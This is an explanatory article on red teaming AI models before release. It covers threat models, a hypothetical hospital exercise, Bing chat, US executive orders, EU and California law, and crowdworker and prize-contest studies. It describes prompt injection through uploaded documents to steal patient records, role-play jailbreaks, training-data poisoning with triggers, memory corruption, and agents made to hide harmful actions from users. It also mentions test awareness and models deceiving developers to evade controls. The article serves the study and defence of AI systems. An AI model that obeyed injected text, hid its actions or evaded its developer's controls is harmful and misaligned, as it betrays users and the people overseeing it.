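# Red teaming of AI models before release

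## What red teaming an AI model involves

Red teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system by attacking it or provoking it to misbehave. The red team may work for the developer, a government body or an outside firm. Red teamers usually work before release, while the developer can still retrain the model, add protections or hold it back. They may test a language model on its own or a finished product, such as one that reads its user's email. The harms they look for include help with weapons, leaked medical records and bad advice.

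*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. In the 1960s the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran Cold War simulations for the US military in which a red team played the Soviet Union. Computer security took up the idea, and by the 1970s "tiger teams" working for the US government were breaking into shared computers to find security flaws before spies did. They got into nearly all the computers they tried. The National Security Agency set up its own red teams in the 1980s. Few AI researchers knew the term when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted a mass red-teaming event for language models, and a US executive order had given the practice a legal definition.

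### From training to release: what a red team can reach

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers build one in stages, and *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) describes the vulnerabilities each stage leaves.

The developer first pretrains the model by having it predict each next word in a very large body of text and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. The resulting model has picked up grammar, facts and whatever dangerous know-how the text contained, and it has no tendency to refuse requests. A red team with access at this point can probe the model's raw knowledge and check whether someone has poisoned the training data by planting examples that make the model misbehave when a certain trigger appears.

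Fine-tuning means training a model further to change its behaviour. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good answers. Then people rate the model's own answers, and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage. A red team that can query versions from before and after fine-tuning can tell whether the model has lost a dangerous ability or merely declines to show it.

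The developer then adds further safeguards around the trained model. A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from giving harmful help, such as refusal training, a filter or limits on who has access. A common one is a classifier, a smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. If the developer can switch these safeguards off one at a time, the red team can find out which ones are preventing harmful help.

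On release, the model becomes part of a product. It receives hidden standing instructions from the company that runs it, searches the web or a company's files, and may operate other software. Attackers can exploit each of these connections. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them against its user's wishes.

Verma and colleagues order attacks by how much access they need. Anyone can type into a chat box. A programmer who connects to the model directly can also adjust its settings, including one that attackers can exploit to reveal the probabilities behind each word. An attacker needs control of a document or web page to plant text where the model will find it, and probably has to be an insider or work for a state to tamper with training data or weights.

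A red team often gets more access to a model than the attackers it imitates, because this helps it find flaws faster. Attackers with less access may be unable to reach some of those flaws. But if the developer publishes the weights, every attacker has full access, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developer can no longer fix copies people have already downloaded.

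Some developers have outside experts test a model well before it is finished. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, describes giving these experts models at varying stages of training and protection. They first help establish how risky the model is without safeguards, then look for gaps in those safeguards in later rounds.

### Capability, safeguards and unprovoked misbehaviour

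Red teams ask three questions that are easy to confuse: what harm the model could help with if nothing stopped it, whether someone can defeat its safeguards, and whether it misbehaves when nobody attacks it.

To learn what a model could help with, the team must disable or bypass its safeguards, because refusals hide its abilities. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months studying this with biosecurity experts, according to *What is Red Teaming?*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anthropic and the experts first agreed on which threats matter, which barriers currently keep people from causing such harm, and which tasks would show whether a model helps someone overcome those barriers. The experts then probed the model through an interface without the monitoring applied to public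 users, and Anthropic taught them how to get around the model's refusals.

In that work, one alarming answer was weak evidence of risk, because a model adds real risk only if it is precise and reliable across a whole series of tasks and improves on what people can already find. OpenAI tested for that improvement in a biology study that randomly assigned half the participants to use the internet and other ordinary sources, and the other half to use those sources plus GPT-4. The study's design is now more useful than its result, which concerned a model from 2023.

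Most people think of red teaming as breaking a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail, for instance by giving it a role to play. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour. It is more worrying because an attacker can reuse it from one request to the next. Red teams usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts graded as having produced the forbidden behaviour. This rate can mislead on its own because a system that refuses everything scores zero, so the team also has to count false positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

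OpenAI also counts as red teaming the search for cases where a user asks an innocent question and gets a dangerous answer. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks independently by operating other software, add the risk that a model will do something its developer never intended in order to finish a job. Sinha and colleagues observe that the agent itself then takes the place of the adversary, and that the closest precedent in security is modelling insider threats. Such tests are vulnerable to test awareness, which means that a model may recognise the test and behave differently because of it.

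A good result on one red-teaming question reveals little about the others. If anyone can jailbreak a model but it has no dangerous knowledge, the failure is mainly embarrassing for its developer. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens and only one weak filter to protect it from misuse is a public danger, even if it behaves well with every well-meaning customer.

### Benchmarks and penetration tests

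A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and scores them the same way, so anyone can compare the results. Verma and colleagues liken benchmarking to running a program's existing tests, and red teaming to discovering a bug and writing a new test for it. Red teamers look where they expect failures, so the number they find depends on their skill and the hours they spend, and does not show how often ordinary users will encounter one. OpenAI acknowledges that red teaming alone does not measure the probability or severity of a harmful output.

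A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. It often finds a specific mistake, such as a form that accepts unchecked input, which a programmer can fix with a small change to the code. Sinha and colleagues explain that AI models are harder to test and fix because engineers can read source code but cannot yet read most of what goes on inside a model, so they often cannot tell why it failed. They also note that some failures emerge only in rare situations that nobody predicted, and that many known weaknesses have no fix. For example, researchers have studied for over a decade how slight changes to a picture can fool an image-recognition system, but have made little progress in preventing it.

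The difference matters in practice to anyone who orders a test. When the 2023 executive order appeared, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned in *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* against conflating red teaming with penetration tests, automated scanning or bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws), all of which the order's definition arguably covered.

Opinions differ on how separate AI red teaming and security red teaming should stay. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of security red teaming, because attackers target the weakest link, whether that is the model or the software around it. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described the preparation and scanning that security teams start with. Opponents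 argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that old structures would hold back a field that is still changing fast. Some want separate centres for reporting AI flaws.

Security and AI red teaming both deal with flaws that have no complete fix, so the existence of such flaws does not settle whether the two fields should merge. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general repair, so engineers block the known exploits and add layers that make attacks harder. The case for merging looks strong for AI products with many tools and access to private data. It is weaker for testing what a model could help someone do, because the scarce skill there is a virologist's judgement of whether an answer would work in a laboratory.

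### One exercise from start to finish

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides an exercise into 15 steps. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* in October 2026. The manual covers agents as well as chatbots and has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, explains persistence as checking whether a break-in can outlast a single conversation, for example by corrupting an agent's memory.

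In a hypothetical case, a hospital group rents a model from a developer to power an assistant that will answer patients' questions, consult the group's documents and book appointments.

The team begins by naming the harm it fears and the person likely to cause it, which together make up most of a threat model. Microsoft's AI red team, which has worked on more than 100 generative AI products, uses a scheme with several parts. The system is whatever the team is testing, from a model to a whole application. The actor is the person the testers imitate, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad intent. Tactics are the broad stages of an attack, and techniques are the methods used within a stage. Where possible, the team matches both to MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, which are public catalogues of how attackers operate. The weakness is the flaw that lets the attack succeed, and the impact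 is the resulting damage.

For the hospital, one actor is a thief who hides a prompt injection in a letter he uploads, to get other patients' records. Another is a parent who asks about a child's dose. The parent isn't attacking the model. The weakness in this case is the model's tendency to guess, and the impact may well be worse than that of the theft. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises consulting people from the relevant field, and for health care it suggests doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lawyers.

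Next, the team decides what access it will have. In black-box testing, the attackers know nothing about how the system works internally. In white-box testing, they know enough to understand how it works, and grey-box testing falls between the two. The team also chooses whether to test the live system or a copy; the hospital would want a copy with made-up patient records. The team cannot look inside the rented model, and the developer's own tests did not cover the hospital's documents or booking software, so the team has to test the whole system. Before the attacks begin, the two sides agree whom to alert if something urgent turns up.

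The attack starts with single prompts. Automated tools try known methods and list the attacks that may have worked. Many of these did not, so specialists check them by hand and improvise from the model's replies. They then reason backwards from the harm, asking what the model would have to send to the records system to get a stranger's record, and what text in a letter could make it send that. They carry the attack through to the end because the rest of the system may ignore a harmful command from the model.

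The team logs its prompts, the model's replies and the conditions of each run. For every successful attack, it also keeps evidence of how far the damage reached. Without these records, nobody could repeat the attack to test the hospital's fix.

A judge, which can be a person or a model, decides whether an attack succeeded, using criteria that the team wrote beforehand. One run is not enough, because language models choose their words partly by chance and an attack that fails once may succeed later. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 per cent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. NeuralTrust lists a measure of this sort, pass@k, among the metrics in the draft of the OWASP manual.

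By the same arithmetic, an attack that fails 100 times in a row could still have a true success rate of nearly 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. The formula also covers only repetitions of one attack, whereas a real attacker can switch to another. The Japan AI Safety Institute cautions that a red team has limited time and money, and that the failure of all its attacks does not guarantee that everyone else's will fail.

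Ranking by severity combines how likely an attack is with how much damage it would do. A leak that takes an expert all afternoon and exposes one appointment would rank below a wrong dose that any parent might receive. The red team can describe what happens to the system, but the hospital's managers have to work out what that means for patients and for the hospital. Serious and urgent findings go to the managers before the report is ready. A developer that tests its own model often publishes the main findings in a system card, a document that describes the tests it ran and what it decided.

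Fixes tend to come in stages. The hospital might cut off the assistant's access to records the same day, add a classifier for uploaded documents the following week, and later rebuild the system so that the assistant can open only the logged-in patient's record. The rebuild is the most reliable fix because it limits access even if the trick succeeds, and Sinha and colleagues recommend designs that do not depend on a perfectly secure model. The developer could also try adversarial training, which means fine-tuning the model on successful attacks paired with the desired behaviour.

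Finally, the team repeats the recorded attacks, tries variants of them, and checks that the fix has not caused new problems or started turning away ordinary patients. According to NeuralTrust's description of the OWASP draft, successful attacks become regression tests that run whenever engineers change the software. Majumdar and colleagues consider red teaming without this feedback loop to be just for show.

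### The bare model and the finished product: Bing chat

Microsoft learned of OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, in October 2022 and later built it into its search engine as Bing chat. The Frontier Model Forum describes two rounds of red teaming. In the first, more than 20 Microsoft specialists from law, policy, engineering, security and other fields probed the raw model without any of the company's own protections. A few national-security specialists also got access, and the team interviewed them about what they saw. The search was open-ended and aimed to find as many ways the model could fail as possible and pick out those that deserved a closer look.

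During Bing chat's development, more than 50 specialists attacked the application with its protections built in. They worked in weekly sprints, testing the highest-priority features and risks and sending written results to the colleagues responsible for measurement and repairs. They found new risks beyond those already listed for the raw model.

Microsoft needed both rounds. If it had tested only the product, it could not have told whether a harmless answer came from the model itself or from a filter that the next product might lack. Testing only the raw model would have missed risks that depend on the application and its setting. Majumdar and colleagues would start before anything is built, by asking whether the problem needs AI and who might misuse the system. They complain that AI companies mostly test what they have already built, as Microsoft did in the second Bing round.

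Microsoft used individual examples from the weekly sprints as seeds for much larger measurement sets. OpenAI describes the same step in more detail. The company starts from a failure that a red teamer found and generates more examples of the same problem, and experts in the subject label a "golden set" of them for scoring future models. One conversation in which a model gives dangerous advice proves that it can happen, and developers can use a few hundred labelled variants to estimate how often it happens on that kind of request and whether a fix made it rarer. The Frontier Model Forum gives no such rates for Bing chat, so its account is evidence of how Microsoft worked but not of how much safer the work made the product.

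## What the 2023 US executive order required and what followed

Microsoft decided for itself how to test Bing chat, and no US law required it to tell the government what its red teams had found. President Joe Biden tried to change that for the largest models with *Executive Order 14110*, issued on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can apply existing laws in new ways but cannot create powers that Congress never granted, and the next president can cancel it.

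### The definition and the duty to report

Section 3(d) defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. Under the definition, the testers are most often dedicated teams using adversarial methods, and the flaws may include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse. Because of the words "often" and "most often", a test can qualify without a dedicated team or the developer's help and, on a generous reading, without adversarial methods. The definition sets no minimum for effort or access and does not specify what result would count as failing.

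Biden left the red-teaming method to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Under section 4.1(a)(ii), NIST had 270 days to write guidelines to help developers red-team their models, and to help provide testbeds, which are facilities equipped for testing. The Energy Department also had 270 days to plan its own tools for checking whether a model's output could pose a nuclear, biological or chemical threat.

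Section 4.2(a)(i) of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from every company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Each company had to report its training plans, and who held the model's weights and how it guarded them. Clause (C), on red teaming, also required the company to hand over the results of tests based on NIST's guidance and describe what it had done to meet safety objectives.

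NIST had not yet written that guidance, so clause (C) also contained a stopgap. Until the guidance existed, companies had to report any red teaming they had done on four subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
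- whether it could replicate itself or spread

Discriminatory outputs appear in the definition but not in this list. The four subjects mostly concern what an unrestricted model can do.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against those uses, so refusal training did not exempt a company from the order's requirements for such models.

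Nobody can tell whether a model meets such a definition before testing it, so Biden set a provisional threshold in computing power. The duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment it reads, so a model with a trillion weights that reads 17 trillion fragments needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the strongest public model when Biden signed, at roughly 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

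Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full capacity, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days.

A company knows roughly how much computing a training run will take before the run starts, which makes the threshold easy to apply. But computing power is only a stand-in for danger, and as training methods improve, developers can get the same dangerous ability from fewer operations. Biden instructed the Commerce Department to update the threshold as needed.

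### What the order left to the companies

Companies had to report tests, but the order did not plainly require them to run any. The interim requirement covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested its models for biological weapons risks had no such results to report. The permanent version referred to tests based on NIST's guidance but did not directly order companies to run them. The leading developers were already testing, as in Anthropic's 2023 biosecurity work, so the gap mattered most for companies that preferred not to look for dangers in their models.

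The order also gave the government no power to block a release. A company that reported that its model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and that it had done nothing about this, would still have met its reporting duty. Officials could then have tried persuasion or looked for another law, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

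Section 2(a), a statement of policy, covers both testing before use and monitoring of performance after deployment. The reporting clause did not require such monitoring. It required a company to keep its information up to date, but not to report accidents or misuse after release.

To reduce harm, the scheme relied on red teams finding the flaws that matter, companies repairing them, and officials learning enough from the reports to act. Red teams miss flaws, and the order had no check on how thoroughly a company had looked for them. Its example of a safety measure was "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests", but a developer can improve that performance by training a model on the attacks in the test, which may do little against slightly different attacks.

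There was better reason to expect officials to learn something from the reports, because before the order they knew only what companies chose to tell them about unreleased models. But companies were to send the reports only to the government, so customers and outside researchers could not have used them to check the tests or the fixes.

### From draft guidance to rescission

NIST's 270-day deadline was July 26, 2024. That month it published a profile of the risks of generative AI and a first draft of guidelines on the misuse of dual-use models. It published a second draft, with an appendix on cyber misuse, in January 2025. In that draft, NIST describes the guidelines as voluntary. They recommend that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk before release and keep watching for misuse afterwards. This combination is closer to the pairing in section 2(a) than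 anything in the reporting clause is. The guidelines were still a draft when the order ended, so the duty to report tests based on them arguably never began.

The Commerce Department tried to turn the reporting duty into a standing regulation. After a pilot survey, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in September 2024. A company would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, including some about red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

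Some results of the government's own red teaming also went unpublished. In October 2024, NIST took part in an exercise at a conference on machine learning and security in Virginia, where participants found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, according to WIRED. One participant recalls in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025) that the group wrote a report on the vulnerabilities, which was never published. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the findings were kept private to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

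The motive for not publishing the report is uncertain. WIRED's sources were anonymous, NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, and the blogger says only that it was January 2025 and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. A former NIST employee also said it had been very difficult to release such studies under Biden. Developers elsewhere never saw the report, so they could not use it to fix the flaws it described. The Decoder notes that the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for the same kind of red teaming.

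President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes separate agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The companies signed voluntarily, so the agreements did not depend on the reporting duty. But the agreements left out other leading developers and did not require anyone to publish results.

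### Executive Order 14409: voluntary access for up to 30 days

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On June 2 Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which brought back early government access to new models in a different form. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, traces the order to the Mythos announcement.

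Under section 3, several agencies first had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach that level, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and help choose those partners. The partners are meant to use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

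Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be before the public launch. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, helping to choose the partners also gives the government a say in who gets a new model early. Under Section 3(c), none of this can be read as authority for a mandatory licence or for clearance before release.

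The term "red teaming" does not appear in the order. A benchmark works well for sorting models, and keeping it classified makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it also prevents outside experts from checking whether the tasks measure real hacking ability. A fixed set of tasks will not reveal dangers that its designers never thought of. Officials would have to look for those during the access period, which the Congressional Research Service expects them to spend probing models for offensive and defensive cyber uses.

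Biden's stopgap list began with biological weapons. Under Trump's order, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered model. The choice of agencies reflects this narrower purpose. The NSA makes the key decision, and NIST's director is only consulted on the design. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift from AI safety to AI security, by which it means protecting AI from threats such as cyberattacks.

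### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The order left the details to a voluntary framework, due by August 1. A White House official said the administration had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials, who had no plans to publish the final version, went through it with staff from selected companies on August 4.

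Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people briefed at those meetings. By their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, few employees would have access, and logs would record who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and they reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version.

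It makes sense to ask for a nearly finished model, since results from an early version may not apply to the one people will use. But if a serious flaw is found 30 days before release, the developer has little time to retrain the model and would probably have to choose between adding a quick filter and delaying the release. OpenAI's practice of giving outside experts several versions during development partly avoids this problem, but it takes more work.

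The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption, and notes that such models did not yet match the best US systems. That is a reason to put closed models first, but a weak reason to leave open ones out altogether. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the last chance to stop a dangerous open model is before its release.

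Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) supports rigorous testing but objects that neither Congress nor the public can see how officials decide. The government answered on October 30, refusing to release any of the 60 pages it had found and citing national security and commercial confidentiality among other grounds, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The withheld records included the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31, which the White House had still not published as of early November.

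The government's list of withheld records shows that the process was in use. It includes 28 messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify trusted partners cleared to receive a model before release. Officials were therefore clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The list gives no information about test results.

The testers' independence is also in question. PBS NewsHour's *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that officials at a Commerce Department centre for AI safety had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story calls the centre CAISSI, apparently a new name for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government.

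### Duties in the European Union and California

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the testing itself. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

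These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but developers do not need its approval before release.

A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out the methods, and developers can sign it to show that they comply. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health.

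California relies more on public disclosure. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law does not prescribe a method of red teaming, but a developer that breaks its published plan risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

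SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around the developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers therefore do not have to report such deception as an incident when a red team provokes it before release, although they may have to cover the finding in their published summary.

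Unlike Biden's reporting clause, the European and Californian laws require companies to report harm after release. The European regulator receives detailed test reports that the public may never see in full, while in California the company publishes its own summary of the tests.

### Should the tests be voluntary or binding?

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that the methods are too new to be written into law. NIST was still revising its draft after more than a year, which gives their argument some support. A statute written for the chatbots of 2023 could also have failed to cover the agents that developers now release. The EU partly addresses this problem by putting a general duty to test in the law and the methods in a code that is easier to change.

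Companies may also be more candid if a bad result will not be used against them. A developer that fears a ban has a reason to test less thoroughly, or to have lawyers edit its testers' reports. Biden's stopgap order created a mild version of this problem, because a company could shorten its report by testing less. A binding duty to test would remove that option, though officials would still have to judge whether the company had made a real effort.

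National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office helped draw up the framework, warned in a talk against overregulation on competitive grounds and called for closer work with industry to counter China (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). A slow or badly designed review could hold US developers back. But developers that sell in Europe and are large enough to fall under California's law already have to test or publish their assessments, so a similar federal duty would add less cost for them than it would have in 2023.

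The main objection to voluntary testing is that a company can decline. The Congressional Research Service warns that voluntary testing will leave gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. In California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that companies would try to cut corners and needed oversight. Even a careful developer has a reason to do so, because it loses ground if it delays a model and its rivals do not. A rule that applied to every developer would remove that disadvantage.

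OpenAI has proposed writing SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law and strengthening CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The proposal would also block states from regulating separately, so OpenAI would accept binding rules in return for having only one set to follow.

There is also doubt about how voluntary the present system is. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on June 26, 2026, and said it had done so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress argues that companies had learned from the export controls on Anthropic two weeks earlier what could happen if they refused, and that the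 result is effectively a licensing system. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that it complied with a government request, but the think tank is inferring, though reasonably, that it did so out of fear of similar treatment. The disclaimer in section 3(c) would not prevent such pressure, because it limits only what that section authorises, not the government's powers under other laws.

One argument for binding rules is that they would limit the government. Published rules would specify what officials may test and when they must finish, and a company that thought it had been treated unfairly could go to court. Under an unpublished framework, companies that attended the briefings have an advantage over those that did not. Stan (2026) makes this complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* on behalf of open-source developers, who were largely left out.

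A binding duty to test and report is easier to defend than a licence that depends on the test results. A licence requires someone to set a pass mark, but even a long run of failed attacks does not prove a model safe. Officials would have to either approve models on inadequate evidence or block them for lack of proof that nobody can supply. A reporting duty is useful even when the evidence is incomplete, provided that someone competent reads the reports and can act on an alarming one.

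A US licence would probably also need a new statute, since courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any agency power of such economic importance. Developers could also challenge the licence as a restraint on speech. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set testing requirements and let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to public disclosure and court review.

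## Experiments with human attackers

Even when a law requires a developer to attack its own model, the results depend on who attacks it. Several groups have studied this by recording large numbers of people as they attacked models, including their failed attempts.

### Crowdworkers against chat assistants, 2022

Anthropic ran one of the first large experiments. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 US crowdworkers, nearly all recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker talked to an assistant and tried to make it behave badly, without knowing which model was answering. At every turn the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, then rated the attack at the end from 0 (a failure) to 4 (very successful).

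The models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and each size had four versions. The plain model was given one sample conversation, and the prompted model was given 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. In the rejection sampling version, the prompted model generated 16 replies and a scoring model selected the two it rated least harmful. Anthropic had trained the scoring model on the workers' choices between replies, and also used its scores to train the fourth version by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

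By the scoring model's measure, only the models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. The scoring model's measure is less trustworthy here because Anthropic had trained the human-feedback models to do well on it. Models that used rejection sampling were the most resistant overall, although Ganguli and colleagues thought this was because they tended to give evasive answers.

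The prompted model did no better than the plain one. This surprised the researchers, because the same kind of prompt had made models less toxic in earlier tests with a fixed list of inputs. A likely reason is that people change tactics when a reply disappoints them, while the inputs in the earlier tests were set in advance.

People also disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Three reviewers reread and rated each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five possible ratings to two, success and failure.

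About 50 people produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. Workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some saved time by reusing one request for insults with a different group and letter each time. The main results held when the researchers adjusted for the most prolific and the most skilled attackers, but adjusting could not account for attacks that nobody had tried. For example, nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had learned some Python. Anthropic's own staff also found role-play jailbreaks that do not appear in the workers' data.

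### Prize contests on AI agents

The workers in 2022 tried to get models to produce offensive or dangerous text. Agents can also spend money or open medical records, and since 2025 the largest public contests have tested whether attackers can make them do so.

Gray Swan, a security startup in Pittsburgh, runs the Arena, a website where people win prizes for breaking models in simulated settings. In March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AISI and several developers, it offered $171,800 in prizes for attacks on AI agents. Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and that more than 62,000 succeeded. In one scenario, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' files, and the attacker had to obtain another person's file. An AI judge first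 decided whether an attack had succeeded, and human experts settled appeals.

The attackers got every model to produce every behaviour they were targeting. The attack success rate per user session was 5.7 per cent when they typed to the agent directly and 27.1 per cent when they used prompt injection. The rate per attempt was about 3.4 per cent (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts), so success rates from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

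Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 of the better attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. The models failed on 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours when each was tried once, and most models failed on nearly all of them within ten tries.

In late 2025 Gray Swan held a contest devoted to prompt injection, with a harder goal. Attackers had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also conceal it in its final answer to the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

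Newer models have since replaced both. The researchers tested one successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on a collection of 2,679 successful attacks from the contest. Of these, 16 per cent worked against it, compared with 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because contestants had developed some of the attacks against the older model. The contest's success rate across all 13 models was 3.2 per cent, close to the 3.4 per cent of the previous spring. The similar rates do not show that security stayed the same, because the models, scenarios and rules had all changed.

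Attacks that worked on strong models often worked on weak ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 collected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the collected attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A developer therefore learns most from attacks that have worked on the most resistant model available.

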